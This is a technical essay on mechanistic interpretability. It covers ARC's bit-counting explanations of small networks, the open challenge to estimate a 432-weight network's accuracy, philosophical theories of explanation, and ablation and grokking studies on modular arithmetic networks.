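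Its researchers instead used approximate symmetries, patterns that nearly repeat within the weights, so that one check could replace several. *AlgZoo* links to the two sets of notes on this work, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton. Hilton estimates the accuracy in two ways, which use different symmetries and so need different amounts of computation.

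Besides surprise accounting, ARC uses a more practical test to assess estimates like these. It compares their mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true accuracy) with that of random sampling given the same amount of computation. On the 32-weight network, the estimates roughly match sampling. ARC thinks it also more or less fully understands the network when measured in bits, but is less sure of this.

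Sampling is hard to match because it is accurate and takes very little computation. One run of the 432-weight network takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, so testing 10,000 random sequences takes about 29 million. For a network with 95.3% accuracy, the resulting estimate would typically be within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. An explanation has to provide an equally good estimate from the weights alone, with the same amount of computation.

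### Why the 432-weight network resisted

At 32 bits each, 432 weights hold 13,824 bits, and training can't have applied more optimisation than the weights can hold. An explanation that used one bit for each linear region would exceed that limit if there were more than 13,824 regions. Over ten steps, the 16 hidden units have in principle 2^160 possible on/off combinations. Most of these can't occur, but listing the ones that can is still infeasible.

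ARC's researchers looked for recognisable features instead, and they found some. After rescaling, four of the hidden units follow simple rules to a good approximation. At each step, with x as the newest number and the values from the previous step on the right:

```
unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
unit 4 = ReLU(x - unit 2 - unit 4)
unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 - x)
unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 - x)
```

Applied to the numbers 3, 1, 5 and 2, these rules give the following values:

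| Newest number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far. Unit 7 holds that maximum minus the newest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the newest one. In the last row, that number is 5, and adding unit 6 to the newest number gives 1 + 2 = 3, the second-largest number in the sequence. Unit 1 combines these four units to leave out the number one step further back.

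Maxima that leave out one number are what the task needs, because when the largest number is left out, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. ARC's researchers used this idea to design a more accurate network by hand, but that does not by itself show that they had explained the trained network.

They did not think so. The five units have few strong connections, which made them easy to isolate, but most of the other 11 are densely connected. Few of the trained network's units correspond to units in the hand-built one. The rules for the five units are also approximate, and the errors matter more for units that depend on several others. No one had worked out how much those errors affect the answers.

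Above all, the features did not lead to an estimate of the network's accuracy. They make it plausible that the network is usually right, but it is wrong on 4.7% of sequences, and an adequate estimate has to recover that figure too. ARC expects this to require combining features with the region-by-region approach, in a way that a program could mostly carry out by itself. It has publicly challenged others to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network from its weights at least as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Because a single guess could be right by luck, the method has to work on average over noisy copies of the network or over networks from different training runs.

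### Observing a correlation and deducing it

Readers of *AlgZoo* attempted the challenge in the comments in early 2026. One found that the signals units 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step are close to a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The weights depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variance, though closer to 95% for some subsets.

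Another reader, Martin Keane, found that setting every number except the two largest to zero raised the network's accuracy to 100%, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Deleting almost any unit reduced the accuracy sharply. Keane also proposed that the network represents the answer with hidden values that follow a spiral over time, and that the output weights convert the angle they have reached into a position. In this account, a smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, distinguishes sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does.

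A respondent asked Keane to turn the argument into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing things like correlations from the weights instead of observing them, but added that Keane seemed to be getting close.

Even a clear correlation measured on a sample of inputs supports a conclusion about other inputs only if they behave in the same way. Ordinary accuracy testing relies on the same assumption. The personal account from ARC extends the ban on such inferences to every component, so a correlation between two units on 100 samples does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", according to the same account.

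Someone who has run 100 of the Boolean circuit's 256 inputs and seen TRUE every time would normally expect TRUE on the rest. Under ARC's rule, those runs count as evidence only for the inputs tested. If the final OR gate is the only structure found so far, each of the other 156 inputs still has a 75% chance of giving TRUE, and the estimated share of TRUE is about 85%. The rule allows running every input because that leaves nothing to extrapolate.

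This strictness makes sense if the aim is to detect failures too rare to show up in samples, but it seems excessive as a general standard for understanding. Keane's spiral could accurately describe how the network works even if nobody derives the 95.3% figure from it. ARC partly concedes this point, describing its approach as ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not as interpretability.

Keane then began to work out from the network's dynamics which ReLUs are active at each step. The pattern was quite stable after a large number arrives, so the remaining steps can be merged into one linear operation. This approach resembles the region-by-region method with far fewer regions, but it had not yet produced an accuracy estimate.

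The challenge for the 432-weight network appears to be still open. As of November 2026, the list of posts on ARC's website included no announcement that anyone had met it. In mid-2026, ARC wrote that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models" and launched a contest on networks with random weights as a first step. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) had already shown that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling on wide networks with random weights.

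### How much the totals depend on the encoding

A total in bits is less objective than it looks, because it depends on what else might have been the case. The circuit's final OR gate counts as 1 bit on the assumption that every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If exclusive-or and its negation were also possible, the OR would count as 2 bits. Each of the seven pairs of gates would also count as 2 bits, because only one of the four types would be the right counterpart. The total would rise from 23 bits to 31.

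The conclusion would stay the same, because the selection needed to produce such a circuit from this wider range would also rise to 31 bits. The order of the two middle explanations is much less robust. They differ by only 0.08 bits, so one extra bit to record that the second pattern concerns NOTs rather than gate types would reverse it.

ARC's count for the ten-weight network is also debatable. In the regions with only one active unit, the ratio of the two coefficients is simply a, b, c or d. ARC had already checked whether each of these is above or below 1, so the 4 bits for comparing the coefficients repeat information already counted. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary, so their input weights only need to have opposite signs, which removes another bit. The four output weights affect the answer only through P and Q, so two signs are enough instead of four. With these reductions,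 the total is 33 bits.

Other choices raise the total. Counting 11 bits for each near-match assumes that the ratio of the coefficients was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If the range were 0 to 8, each match would be worth 13 bits, which would add 4 bits to the total.

This would not matter much if there were a firm figure to compare the total with. The Boolean circuit has one, because its builder knew exactly what he had selected, but nobody has measured how many bits of optimisation training applied to the ten-weight network. The only firm limit is the 320 bits that ten 32-bit weights can hold, and totals of 33, 40 and 44 are far below it. The stopping rule can therefore detect an explanation that is much too long, such as a list of regions for a deep network, but it only weakly supports the claim that 40 bits amount to a full understanding.

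ARC's current best guess is that structure is a form of compression, related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. That length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. The difference is usually negligible for an object of millions of bits, but it could easily exceed the total length of a 23-bit or 40-bit explanation.

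## Whether a shorter account explains why the network works

ARC's score in bits rewards short accounts, but shortness alone doesn't make an account explanatory. A zip file is shorter than the original, but reading it doesn't obviously help anyone understand the contents better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this example to argue that explanations are compressions that help someone understand. Philosophers have long disagreed about which compressions those are, mostly when discussing laws of nature and mathematical proofs. Their theories also apply to ARC's circuit that always outputs TRUE.

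### Three questions about one circuit

A three-gate version is small enough to follow by hand. The top gate computes "x1 and x2", the bottom gate computes "not x1, or not x2", and a final OR combines their outputs.

| x1 | x2 | Top gate | Bottom gate | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
| TRUE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE |
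| TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

If the circuit's job is to output TRUE, the output column shows whether it is correct. Each full row traces how the circuit reaches that output in one run. Explaining why the circuit works on every input also requires finding something the rows have in common. Here, the bottom gate is TRUE whenever the top gate is FALSE. Comparing the rows can reveal this, but only the rules of logic show that it must hold.

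These questions roughly match three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed in 1982 for any machine that processes information, and that Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. The implementation level covers the arithmetic and the hardware, which researchers already know essentially everything about. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and what its intermediate values represent. The computational level covers the goal and why the procedure achieves it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. A complete table can test only behavioural faithfulness.

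*Evaluating Explanations* calls the trace of a run the straightforward explanation. It accepts the trace as a valid explanation, and even as a formal proof of that one output, but rates it as poor because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately.

That verdict seems right, but one of the paper's formulas doesn't support it. The formula for co-explanation compares how probable an explanation makes all the results together with how probable it makes them one by one:

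```
co-explanation = log2( P(all results) / product of P(each result) )
```

The traces and a full account of the circuit both make every output certain, so each scores log2(1), which is zero. The full account's advantage over the traces must therefore come from something other than this score, such as simplicity. For the original circuit with eight inputs, the vague claim that all 256 outputs are the same, with TRUE and FALSE equally likely, would score 255 bits.

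### Fewer facts to accept

Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains by reducing the number of independent facts people have to accept as given. For instance, the kinetic theory of gases derives several laws about gases from the assumption that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The laws of mechanics also yield the orbits of the planets. Roughly, two facts are independent if there can be sufficient grounds for accepting one that aren't sufficient for accepting the other.

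By this standard, the 256 rows for the eight-input circuit are independent when someone learns them by testing. Joining them with "and" does not reduce the number of independent facts, because each row still needs its own grounds. The rule "always TRUE" has the same problem if the 256 runs are the only evidence for it. The account in which the bottom half negates the top half needs only 23 facts about gates and connections, and every row follows from them.

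The wiring diagram alone is also shorter than the table. Its 15 gates and 30 connections amount to 45 facts, which imply all 256 rows. But someone could read the whole diagram without seeing why the output never changes.

Friedman's formal definition has the opposite problem. Under it, a statement explains something only if it can't be split into parts that people could accept separately. Anyone can check the 23 facts one at a time, and none of them implies a single row by itself, so the definition, taken literally, implies that the facts explain nothing. Kitcher made a related criticism of Friedman in 1976. Friedman was writing about general laws, so a single circuit may also be an unfair test of his definition.

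*Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) develops a different version of the theory. According to *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011), this version favours explanations that derive many conclusions from few patterns of argument, as long as the patterns are strict enough that they can't be used to derive almost any conclusion. The account of the circuit fits this well, because it repeats one pattern, "these two gates have opposite outputs, so the next two do as well", from the inputs to the final gate. But tracing also uses a single pattern, which is to apply each gate's rule in turn and read off the last value. It derives all 256 rows and works on every other circuit too. Kitcher deliberately left open how to weigh the number of patterns against their strictness, so the theory doesn't clearly favour either the account or tracing.

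Gijsbers raises a more serious objection, that Kitcher's theory lets the complete table explain itself. The pattern "the output for input a is TRUE, therefore the output for input a is TRUE", restricted to the 256 inputs, derives every row from itself. Kitcher tried to exclude such patterns by rejecting any that could derive every possible sentence once the restrictions on what to fill in were removed. This pattern passes because even without those restrictions it can derive only sentences about outputs being TRUE. Gijsbers notes that a later theory by Schurz and Lambert avoids the problem by counting how many facts remain underived, but concludes that unification is neither necessary nor sufficient for explanation.

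Explanations often run in only one direction, even when deductions can run in both. The height of a flagpole and the position of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. Someone can also calculate the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a way to account for this difference. On Woodward's view, an explanation shows how a result would have been different if the things it depends on had been different. A taller flagpole would have cast a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by lowering the lamp wouldn't make the flagpole taller.

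In the three-gate circuit, replacing the bottom OR with an AND makes the output FALSE whenever the inputs differ. Replacing the top AND with an OR does no harm, because it only makes the top gate TRUE more often. This improves the explanation by showing that the bottom half doesn't have to be the exact negation of the top half, as long as it is TRUE whenever the top half is FALSE. The original table doesn't show the effects of these changes, which is also why researchers test accounts on altered networks.

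We can know that a part matters without knowing what it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. In one of their examples, from neuroscience, temporarily silencing a region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect partly reflects disruption to other circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region does.

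The circuit has a simpler version of this problem. Forcing the bottom gate to FALSE makes the output FALSE in the first three rows of the table. If the bottom gate were stuck at TRUE, forcing it to FALSE would have the same effect, and the intact circuit's output column would also be the same. Only the last row of the traces, where the bottom gate is FALSE, shows that the gate is not stuck.

Interventions don't explain the final step, however, because nobody can alter logic to see what would happen if a statement and its negation were both false. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some physical facts have non-causal explanations, which rely on facts that are necessary in a stronger sense than ordinary causal laws. The circuit seems to need both a causal and a non-causal explanation, since its wiring explains why the halves have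 opposite outputs and logic explains why one of two opposites is always TRUE.

### Proofs that verify and proofs that explain

Testing the eight-input circuit on all 256 possible inputs is a valid proof by cases. Philosophers of mathematics ask whether such a proof can also explain its conclusion. Mark Steiner wrote in 1978 that mathematicians distinguish "proofs that merely demonstrate from proofs which explain" (quoted in D'Alessandro, *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*).

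Weber and Verhoeven (2002) describe Steiner's test for explanatory proofs in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*. Steiner counts a proof as explanatory if it relies on a property that distinguishes the thing in question from others in the same family, and if the result evidently depends on that property. The proof that the bottom half negates the top half meets this test, because most circuits of the same shape lack the property and the argument fails for them. The proof by cases doesn't single out any such property. But Weber and Verhoeven point out that Steiner never defined what a family is. If the family includes only circuits with a negated copy, the property doesn't distinguish this circuit from the others.

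The 256 outputs might all be TRUE for one reason, or for several unrelated reasons that happen to cover every case. Someone who generated random circuits until one passed all 256 tests wouldn't know which kind they had found. Lange argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that the notion of a mathematical coincidence makes sense only in terms of mathematical explanation. Anyone who thinks these two kinds of circuit really differ therefore has a reason to accept that mathematical explanations exist.

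None of this requires every explanation to be a proof, an assumption D'Alessandro calls "proof chauvinism" and rejects. If D'Alessandro is right, an account of a network could explain its success without yielding a good accuracy bound, and a failed proof wouldn't by itself show that the account explains nothing.

### Block's lookup-table machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* gives the best-known argument that behaviour doesn't settle what goes on inside a system. Block asks readers to imagine an enormous but finite list of every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. Each time the person types again, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. It would answer sensibly whatever anyone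 typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

One objection is that such a machine is impossible. Block cites a rough estimate that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, but replies that the example only has to be logically possible. The objection doesn't apply to networks with few possible inputs, because a lookup table for them is small enough to build. A table of answers for addition modulo 113 takes up about 11 kilobytes, so a program that uses it can match a perfectly accurate network on every pair without doing any addition.

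Daniel Dennett suggested that intelligence also requires avoiding exponential growth in the search. Block answers that this concedes the point, because it sets a condition on how information is processed. Others suspect Block of chauvinism towards minds unlike ours. He replies that intelligent Martians could process information very differently from humans, and that his argument excludes only one very simple kind of processing. He admits he can't say exactly what richer processing would have to include.

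A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour is at fault rather than its processes. Whether or not this reply works for conversation, it cannot be made for modular addition, because the lookup program and the network give the same answer to every possible question.

For small networks, Block's argument shows that knowing a network gives correct outputs is different from knowing how it produces them, though he wanted to show more than this. It doesn't show that anything is missing once someone has both checked the outputs and traced the processing, because the traces of a lookup program and a network would look completely different.

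### Whether "why" is only a convenience

Suppose a computer records the value of every gate in every run of the eight-input circuit, 3,840 values in all. Each run's trace proves that one output is correct, and together the traces prove that the circuit never outputs FALSE. A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion with less reading, which helps people because their memory and patience are limited. On a deflationary view, a being that could take in all 3,840 values at once would have no questions left, and asking why the circuit works is only asking for a more convenient arrangement of known facts.

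The view has some support among philosophers. Carl Hempel, who developed the best-known account of explanation as deduction from laws, regarded comprehensibility as a matter of psychology rather than logic. In 1987, Resnik and Kushner objected to Steiner that mathematicians rarely describe themselves as explaining.

Friedman replies to Hempel that a psychological notion can still be objective. Rational belief concerns people's minds, but whether given evidence makes a belief rational doesn't vary from person to person. He also argues that having grounds to believe something isn't the same as understanding it. A falling barometer gives good grounds to expect a storm but doesn't explain the storm. His reply shows that one explanation can be objectively better than another, but not what a being with unlimited memory would be missing, since the traces, unlike the barometer, follow the causes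 of each output.

A defender of Woodward's theory can answer that records of past runs don't show what an altered circuit would do. This works against the table and the traces, but the deflationist can add the wiring diagram and simulate any alteration. There are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, ways to choose the 15 gates and place the NOTs, so even a record of all the altered circuits would be finite. The deflationist can also answer Lange's appeal to coincidence by saying that calling something a coincidence only means that it isn't worth looking for a connection.

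The argument from negation covers circuits with any number of inputs, which no finite record can do. It also shows that the details of the top half don't matter as long as the bottom half negates it. This is a fact about the circuits, regardless of whether anyone finds it convenient.

The general argument is more than a summary of one circuit's traces, because it supports conclusions that those traces don't. A deflationist may reply that this is mostly a fact about other circuits. The reply seems fair for someone who will only ever use this circuit, unaltered, but it shows only that they have no practical need for the general argument.

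### Explanations that no person can read

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who named it, think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if it is true. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) does not rely on this conjecture. ARC expects that the structure of networks will in general be too complex for people to understand fully. An explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output.

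The estimate must still rest on a reason found in the network's structure, not on a sample of runs, but it may also require some enumeration. ARC describes a circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first 10 affect the output. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those 10 bits. ARC regards the 49% as randomness that nothing explains, so the algorithm has to run all 1,024 cases. In this example, the explanation identifies the 10 bits that matter, which leaves a domain small enough to test exhaustively.

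ARC also ran into a version of the self-explanation problem. An explanation could include the average output, and the algorithm could copy it. ARC's solution is to split the input into a context and a remainder, then require good estimates for randomly chosen contexts. A single memorised number is no longer enough, and the explanation has to stay short, so it can't list the answers for many contexts.

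Explanations that no human has to read weaken the claim that explanations serve only human convenience. A deflationist could still say that they are a convenience for a computer with limited time. Friedman ties explanation to understanding, so an unreadable explanation also seems incomplete by his standard, because it is unclear who or what would understand it. That may not matter for estimating how often a network fails, but it matters more if people want to learn a principle they can apply to other networks.

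### Why training produced these weights

Even a full explanation of why a network's computation works doesn't explain why training arrived at that computation. Theiss and colleagues trained exclusive-or networks on the same four examples, but different random starting points led to six types of solution. The table of outputs can't show why a network became one type rather than another. The final weights show which type it became but not why, because other starting points or training methods might have led to the same weights.

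The always-TRUE circuit has the same gap. ARC's researcher built it by making a negated copy, but someone could have found an identical circuit by random search, and no one could tell from the wiring which method produced it. Block similarly thinks his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it.

Explaining the outcome of training requires evidence about training, such as saved weights from earlier steps, or repeated runs with a different starting point or different examples. ARC proposes a "train and explain" procedure that would use some of this evidence. A second algorithm would receive the same random choices as the training algorithm and build an explanation as the network develops, taking time at most proportional to the training time. This is meant to make the explanation of the finished network easier to find. Why training favoured that network over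 another equally accurate one would remain a separate question.

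## Predicting what happens when the weights change

A complete table of a network's inputs and outputs describes the network at one setting of its weights. If someone deletes a hidden unit, adds noise or continues training, any row may become wrong, and the table doesn't show which rows do. An account of how the network works might identify them. In Woodward's theory, an explanation must provide this kind of information.

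When the weights of a single small network change, running it again is better than predicting what it will do. A new run takes seconds or minutes, requires no theory and gives the exact result, while a prediction may be wrong. Prediction becomes more useful when there are too many altered networks to test, when a change can take any value in a range, or when the altered weights do not exist yet.

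### When rerunning the tests is not enough

The permutation networks that Wu and colleagues trained have 128 hidden units, and running one of them on every input took 2.2 seconds. At that speed, testing every way to delete a few units soon takes a long time:

| Units deleted together | Altered networks | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 8,128 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 341,376 | 9 days |
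| 4 | 10,668,000 | 9 months |

A search can avoid trying every combination by deleting the unit whose removal does the least harm, retesting the remaining units, and repeating. Choosing four units this way takes 506 runs, or about 19 minutes. This method can miss a pair of units whose effects cancel, because deleting either one alone does harm. Ordinary training also chooses among a vast number of possible edits, by following the slope of the loss, and doesn't require an explanation of the mechanism. A mechanistic explanation therefore has to improve on these methods as well as on exhaustive testing.

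Suppose someone wants to know how far they can lower a continuous value between 0 and 1 before the network makes its first error. Repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining interval narrows the answer to within 0.001 in ten runs. But this works only if a network that fails at one value also fails at every lower value, and no number of separate runs can establish that. The inequalities for the exclusive-or network cover every value at once.

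The effects of further training can't be tested until the training has happened. For a small network, it is usually easiest to train a copy and test it. A forecast would be more useful if training were expensive or if someone had to decide whether to stop training.

### Weakening attention in the maximum-of-four network

The networks that find the largest of four numbers are a good example of a continuous change. The calculation below is an idealisation based on averages published by Gross and colleagues, who do not report the result themselves.

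In these networks, a token's attention score rises by about 1.236 with each step in its size, and the attention head copies the tokens it attends to. Multiplying the query matrix by a number s multiplies every score by s. One step up in token size then multiplies the attention by exp(1.236s), which is 3.44 when s is 1. If copying is perfect and nothing else affects the logits, each token raises only its own logit, in proportion to the attention it receives.

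Suppose the largest token appears once and a token j steps smaller appears n times. The network gives the smaller token as its answer when the n copies together receive more attention than the single maximum:

```
n * exp(-1.236 * s * j) > 1
which means    s < ln(n) / (1.236 * j)
```

Three copies of the next token down therefore win when s is below ln(3)/1.236, or about 0.89. Two copies win when it is below about 0.56. One copy never wins as long as s is positive. Counting the sequences of each kind gives the accuracy:

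| Value of s | Sequences that fail | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.89 | None | 0 | 100% |
| 0.56 to 0.89 | One maximum with three copies of the next token down | 252 | 99.998% |
| 0.44 to 0.56 | Also one maximum with exactly two copies of the next token down | 23,688 | 99.86% |
| Just above 0 | One maximum with any repeated smaller token | 1,008,000 | 94.0% |

Sequences such as (49, 49, 49, 50) fail first, then ones such as (12, 49, 49, 50). When s is exactly zero, all four positions receive equal attention, so four different tokens tie. If ties count as errors, accuracy drops from 94% to about 3%. Someone who tested only s = 0.1 and s = 0.01 would have no warning of this drop.

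A trained network would not follow these thresholds exactly, so the order of the failures is a safer prediction than the exact values. The correct entry in a row of the copying table is on average about 21.7 above the others. If another part of the network raised the logit for 49 by one relative to the logit for 50, the first failure would come at about 0.96 instead of 0.89. The rise in attention per step also varies between networks, and a change of one standard deviation either way puts the threshold at 0.85 or 0.93.

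A table that includes the logits would provide part of this prediction, because (49, 49, 49, 50) already has a narrow margin when s is 1. But the size of the margin doesn't show whether a given change will widen or close it. According to the account, lowering s closes this margin, while doubling s would widen it from about 1.5 to about 13. Doubling s should not help with sequences of only the lowest tokens, where the copying itself fails.

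To test the prediction, someone could list the 252 sequences in advance, lower s in small steps and check whether those sequences fail first. They would need to evaluate each altered network exhaustively, because other sequences might fail earlier for a reason that the account leaves out. That takes a little over two minutes per network, so it is practical for a few values of s.

### Deletion tests

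A simpler test is to delete a part that should not matter. In the same networks, the part of the attention score that depends on position has an average size of 0.31, a quarter of one step in token size. Gross and colleagues first inferred that this part was unimportant, then set it to zero. The average accuracy was almost unchanged at 99.93%.

The prediction could have failed, so its success supports the account. The test was not very demanding, though, because the same prediction follows from any account in which the network ignores the order of the numbers. The average would also hide any changes that cancelled out. If some sequences became right and an equal number became wrong, only comparing the complete tables from before and after would show it.

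Nanda and colleagues made more specific deletions in their network for addition modulo 113. The matrix that turns the hidden units into logits is close to a combination of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five main frequencies. Restricting the hidden units' values to the ten matching directions halved the loss, from 0.00000024 to 0.00000012. Removing only those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. Because the next step is linear, both changes are equivalent to editing the weights that follow the hidden units.

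Their account implies that the second deletion should be disastrous and the first fairly harmless, but not that the first should halve the loss. One can explain the improvement afterwards by supposing that the deleted parts were interfering with the answer, but the test was not designed to check this. If the loss had doubled from such a tiny starting value, it would have been just as easy to say that the deleted parts helped a little.

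Whether a deletion counts as harmless also depends on the measure. When Nanda and colleagues removed the connection that bypasses the hidden layer, accuracy did not change, but the loss nearly quadrupled, to 0.00000091. A prediction of "no effect" would have missed the change in the network's confidence.

Ablations therefore support an explanation most strongly when researchers have stated beforehand what they will change, what they will measure and which results would count against the explanation. Otherwise, too many outcomes can be made to fit it. Even a correct prediction is weak evidence if rival explanations make the same prediction. Wu and colleagues showed this with the alterations that Stander and colleagues had used to test their coset explanation.

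### A general method that forms before test accuracy rises

Nanda and colleagues also used their account to study earlier stages of training. Their network fitted its training pairs quickly but failed on most other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This delayed success is called grokking. A table of answers from halfway through would suggest that the network had only memorised its examples.

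They devised two measures to look for the general method in the logits of each earlier version. Restricted loss keeps only the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five main frequencies, so it is low if those waves alone give the right answers. Excluded loss removes only those waves. They measured it on the training pairs, where it is low if the network can still answer from memory.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
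|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Continues to fall | Drops suddenly |

In the middle period, the network comes to rely on the waves even for pairs it has already memorised, so removing the waves does more and more damage. The general method is forming while the test results are still poor. Nanda and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training and removes the memorised solution once the general one can replace it. In their experiments, the improvement came later with less weight decay and did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint.

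This is good evidence about how the method developed, but it was not a forecast. Both measures require the five main frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues took from the finished network, so someone watching at epoch 5,000 would not have known which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

A measure that does not require the final frequencies would be more useful for forecasting. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) propose using the share of waves in a weight matrix that are more than half as strong as the strongest. This share falls when a few frequencies become dominant. In their networks, its turning point nearly coincided with the levelling off of test accuracy, so it gave little advance warning.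 The measure works for addition but not for multiplication, where the network uses all frequencies and a different measure changes instead.

### One algorithm, different responses

The account for addition seems easy to extend to subtraction. Replacing a + b with a - b in the formulas gives a method that works equally well in theory. If networks used this method, keeping only the main frequencies should be as harmless for subtraction as it is for addition.

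Furuta and colleagues tested this on transformers trained to add or subtract modulo 97. They split the logits into the main frequencies, the other frequencies and a remainder, then measured the loss with some of these parts removed.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00000010 | 0.00000013 |
| Main frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.71 |
| Main and other frequencies | 0.00000005 | 0.56 |
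| Main frequencies and remainder | 0.00000010 | 0.0000053 |

Keeping only the main frequencies improves performance on addition but raises the loss on subtraction by a factor of about five million. Most of that increase comes from removing the remainder, since removing only the other frequencies leaves the loss very small. The main frequencies still carry a lot of information about subtraction, because the loss stays well below the 4.57 that would result from treating all 97 answers as equally likely. But they are not the whole method, which the extended account would require them to be.

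One possible reason is that subtraction, unlike addition, depends on the order of the numbers. These transformers encode both numbers the same way and have no position encoding, so they can distinguish a - b from b - a only because they produce the answer at b's position. Making this distinction may require extra mechanisms that the decomposition puts in the remainder. This explanation came after the result, so it needs its own test. One could add position encodings, retrain the transformers and check whether the remainder becomes less important.

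Even when two networks use the same algorithm, they can respond differently to the same change. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two layers of 256 hidden units on addition modulo 31. For some networks, they rescaled the training signal so that every first-layer unit received a signal of the same size. Both kinds of network learned to add with waves. Ordinary training concentrated the computation in about 154 units, as measured by the spread of their outgoing weights, while the equalised signal distributed it over about 254.

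| Test | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Units deleted, most harmful first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of units removable, smallest outgoing weights first, with accuracy still at 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs of further training to reach 90% on subtraction | 640 | 1,540 |

A new network needs about 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, so having learned addition helps only the concentrated network. Sager and colleagues traced much of this advantage to hidden units that ordinary training had left nearly unused. When they removed those units from the concentrated network, its accuracy on addition did not change, but in that set of runs it needed 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652.

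The phrase "adds numbers with waves" therefore leaves out information in the weights that is needed to predict the effect of deletion or retraining. A more detailed account can make such predictions possible. Sager and colleagues showed in a simplified model that spreading a computation over more units should make it less sensitive to random deletions, and the trained networks behaved as predicted.

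### Building a corrected network by hand

If an account identifies the cause of a network's errors, it should also suggest how to remove them. ARC did this with some of the AlgZoo networks that find the position of the second-largest number. In the one with ten weights, the errors came from pairs of coefficients that should have been equal but differed by about 1 part in 2,048. Setting every weight to 1 or -1 makes them exactly equal. If the two numbers are x and y, the two hidden units then finish with the values

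```
u' = ReLU(y - x)
v' = ReLU(x - y)
```

and the logit for the second position minus the logit for the first is

```
2*v' - 2*u' = 2*(x - y)
```

This is positive exactly when y is the smaller of the two, so the hand-built network is always right for unequal numbers. The formula covers all real inputs, and there are infinitely many of them, so no test could establish this by checking them one by one.

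ARC's work on longer sequences also led to improved networks:

| Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy of trained network | Accuracy of hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

The result for two numbers is the best support for an account, because the correction changes the coefficients that, according to the account, cause the errors. The result for ten numbers is much weaker support. The hand-built network has 22 hidden units instead of 16, and few of the trained network's units correspond to any of them, so the result doesn't show which change would repair the trained network.

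### Scoring an estimate on noisy copies

ARC's challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network involves a more systematic test. Everyone already knows that the answer is 95.3%, so a method could return that number without reading a single weight. ARC therefore recommends a cheap way to score methods on many altered networks:

1. Make copies of the network and add random noise to the weights of each, enough to change its accuracy significantly.
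2. Apply the method to each copy's weights to estimate that copy's accuracy.
3. Measure each copy's actual accuracy by running it.
4. Square the differences between the estimates and the actual values, and average them.
5. Compare the result with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation.

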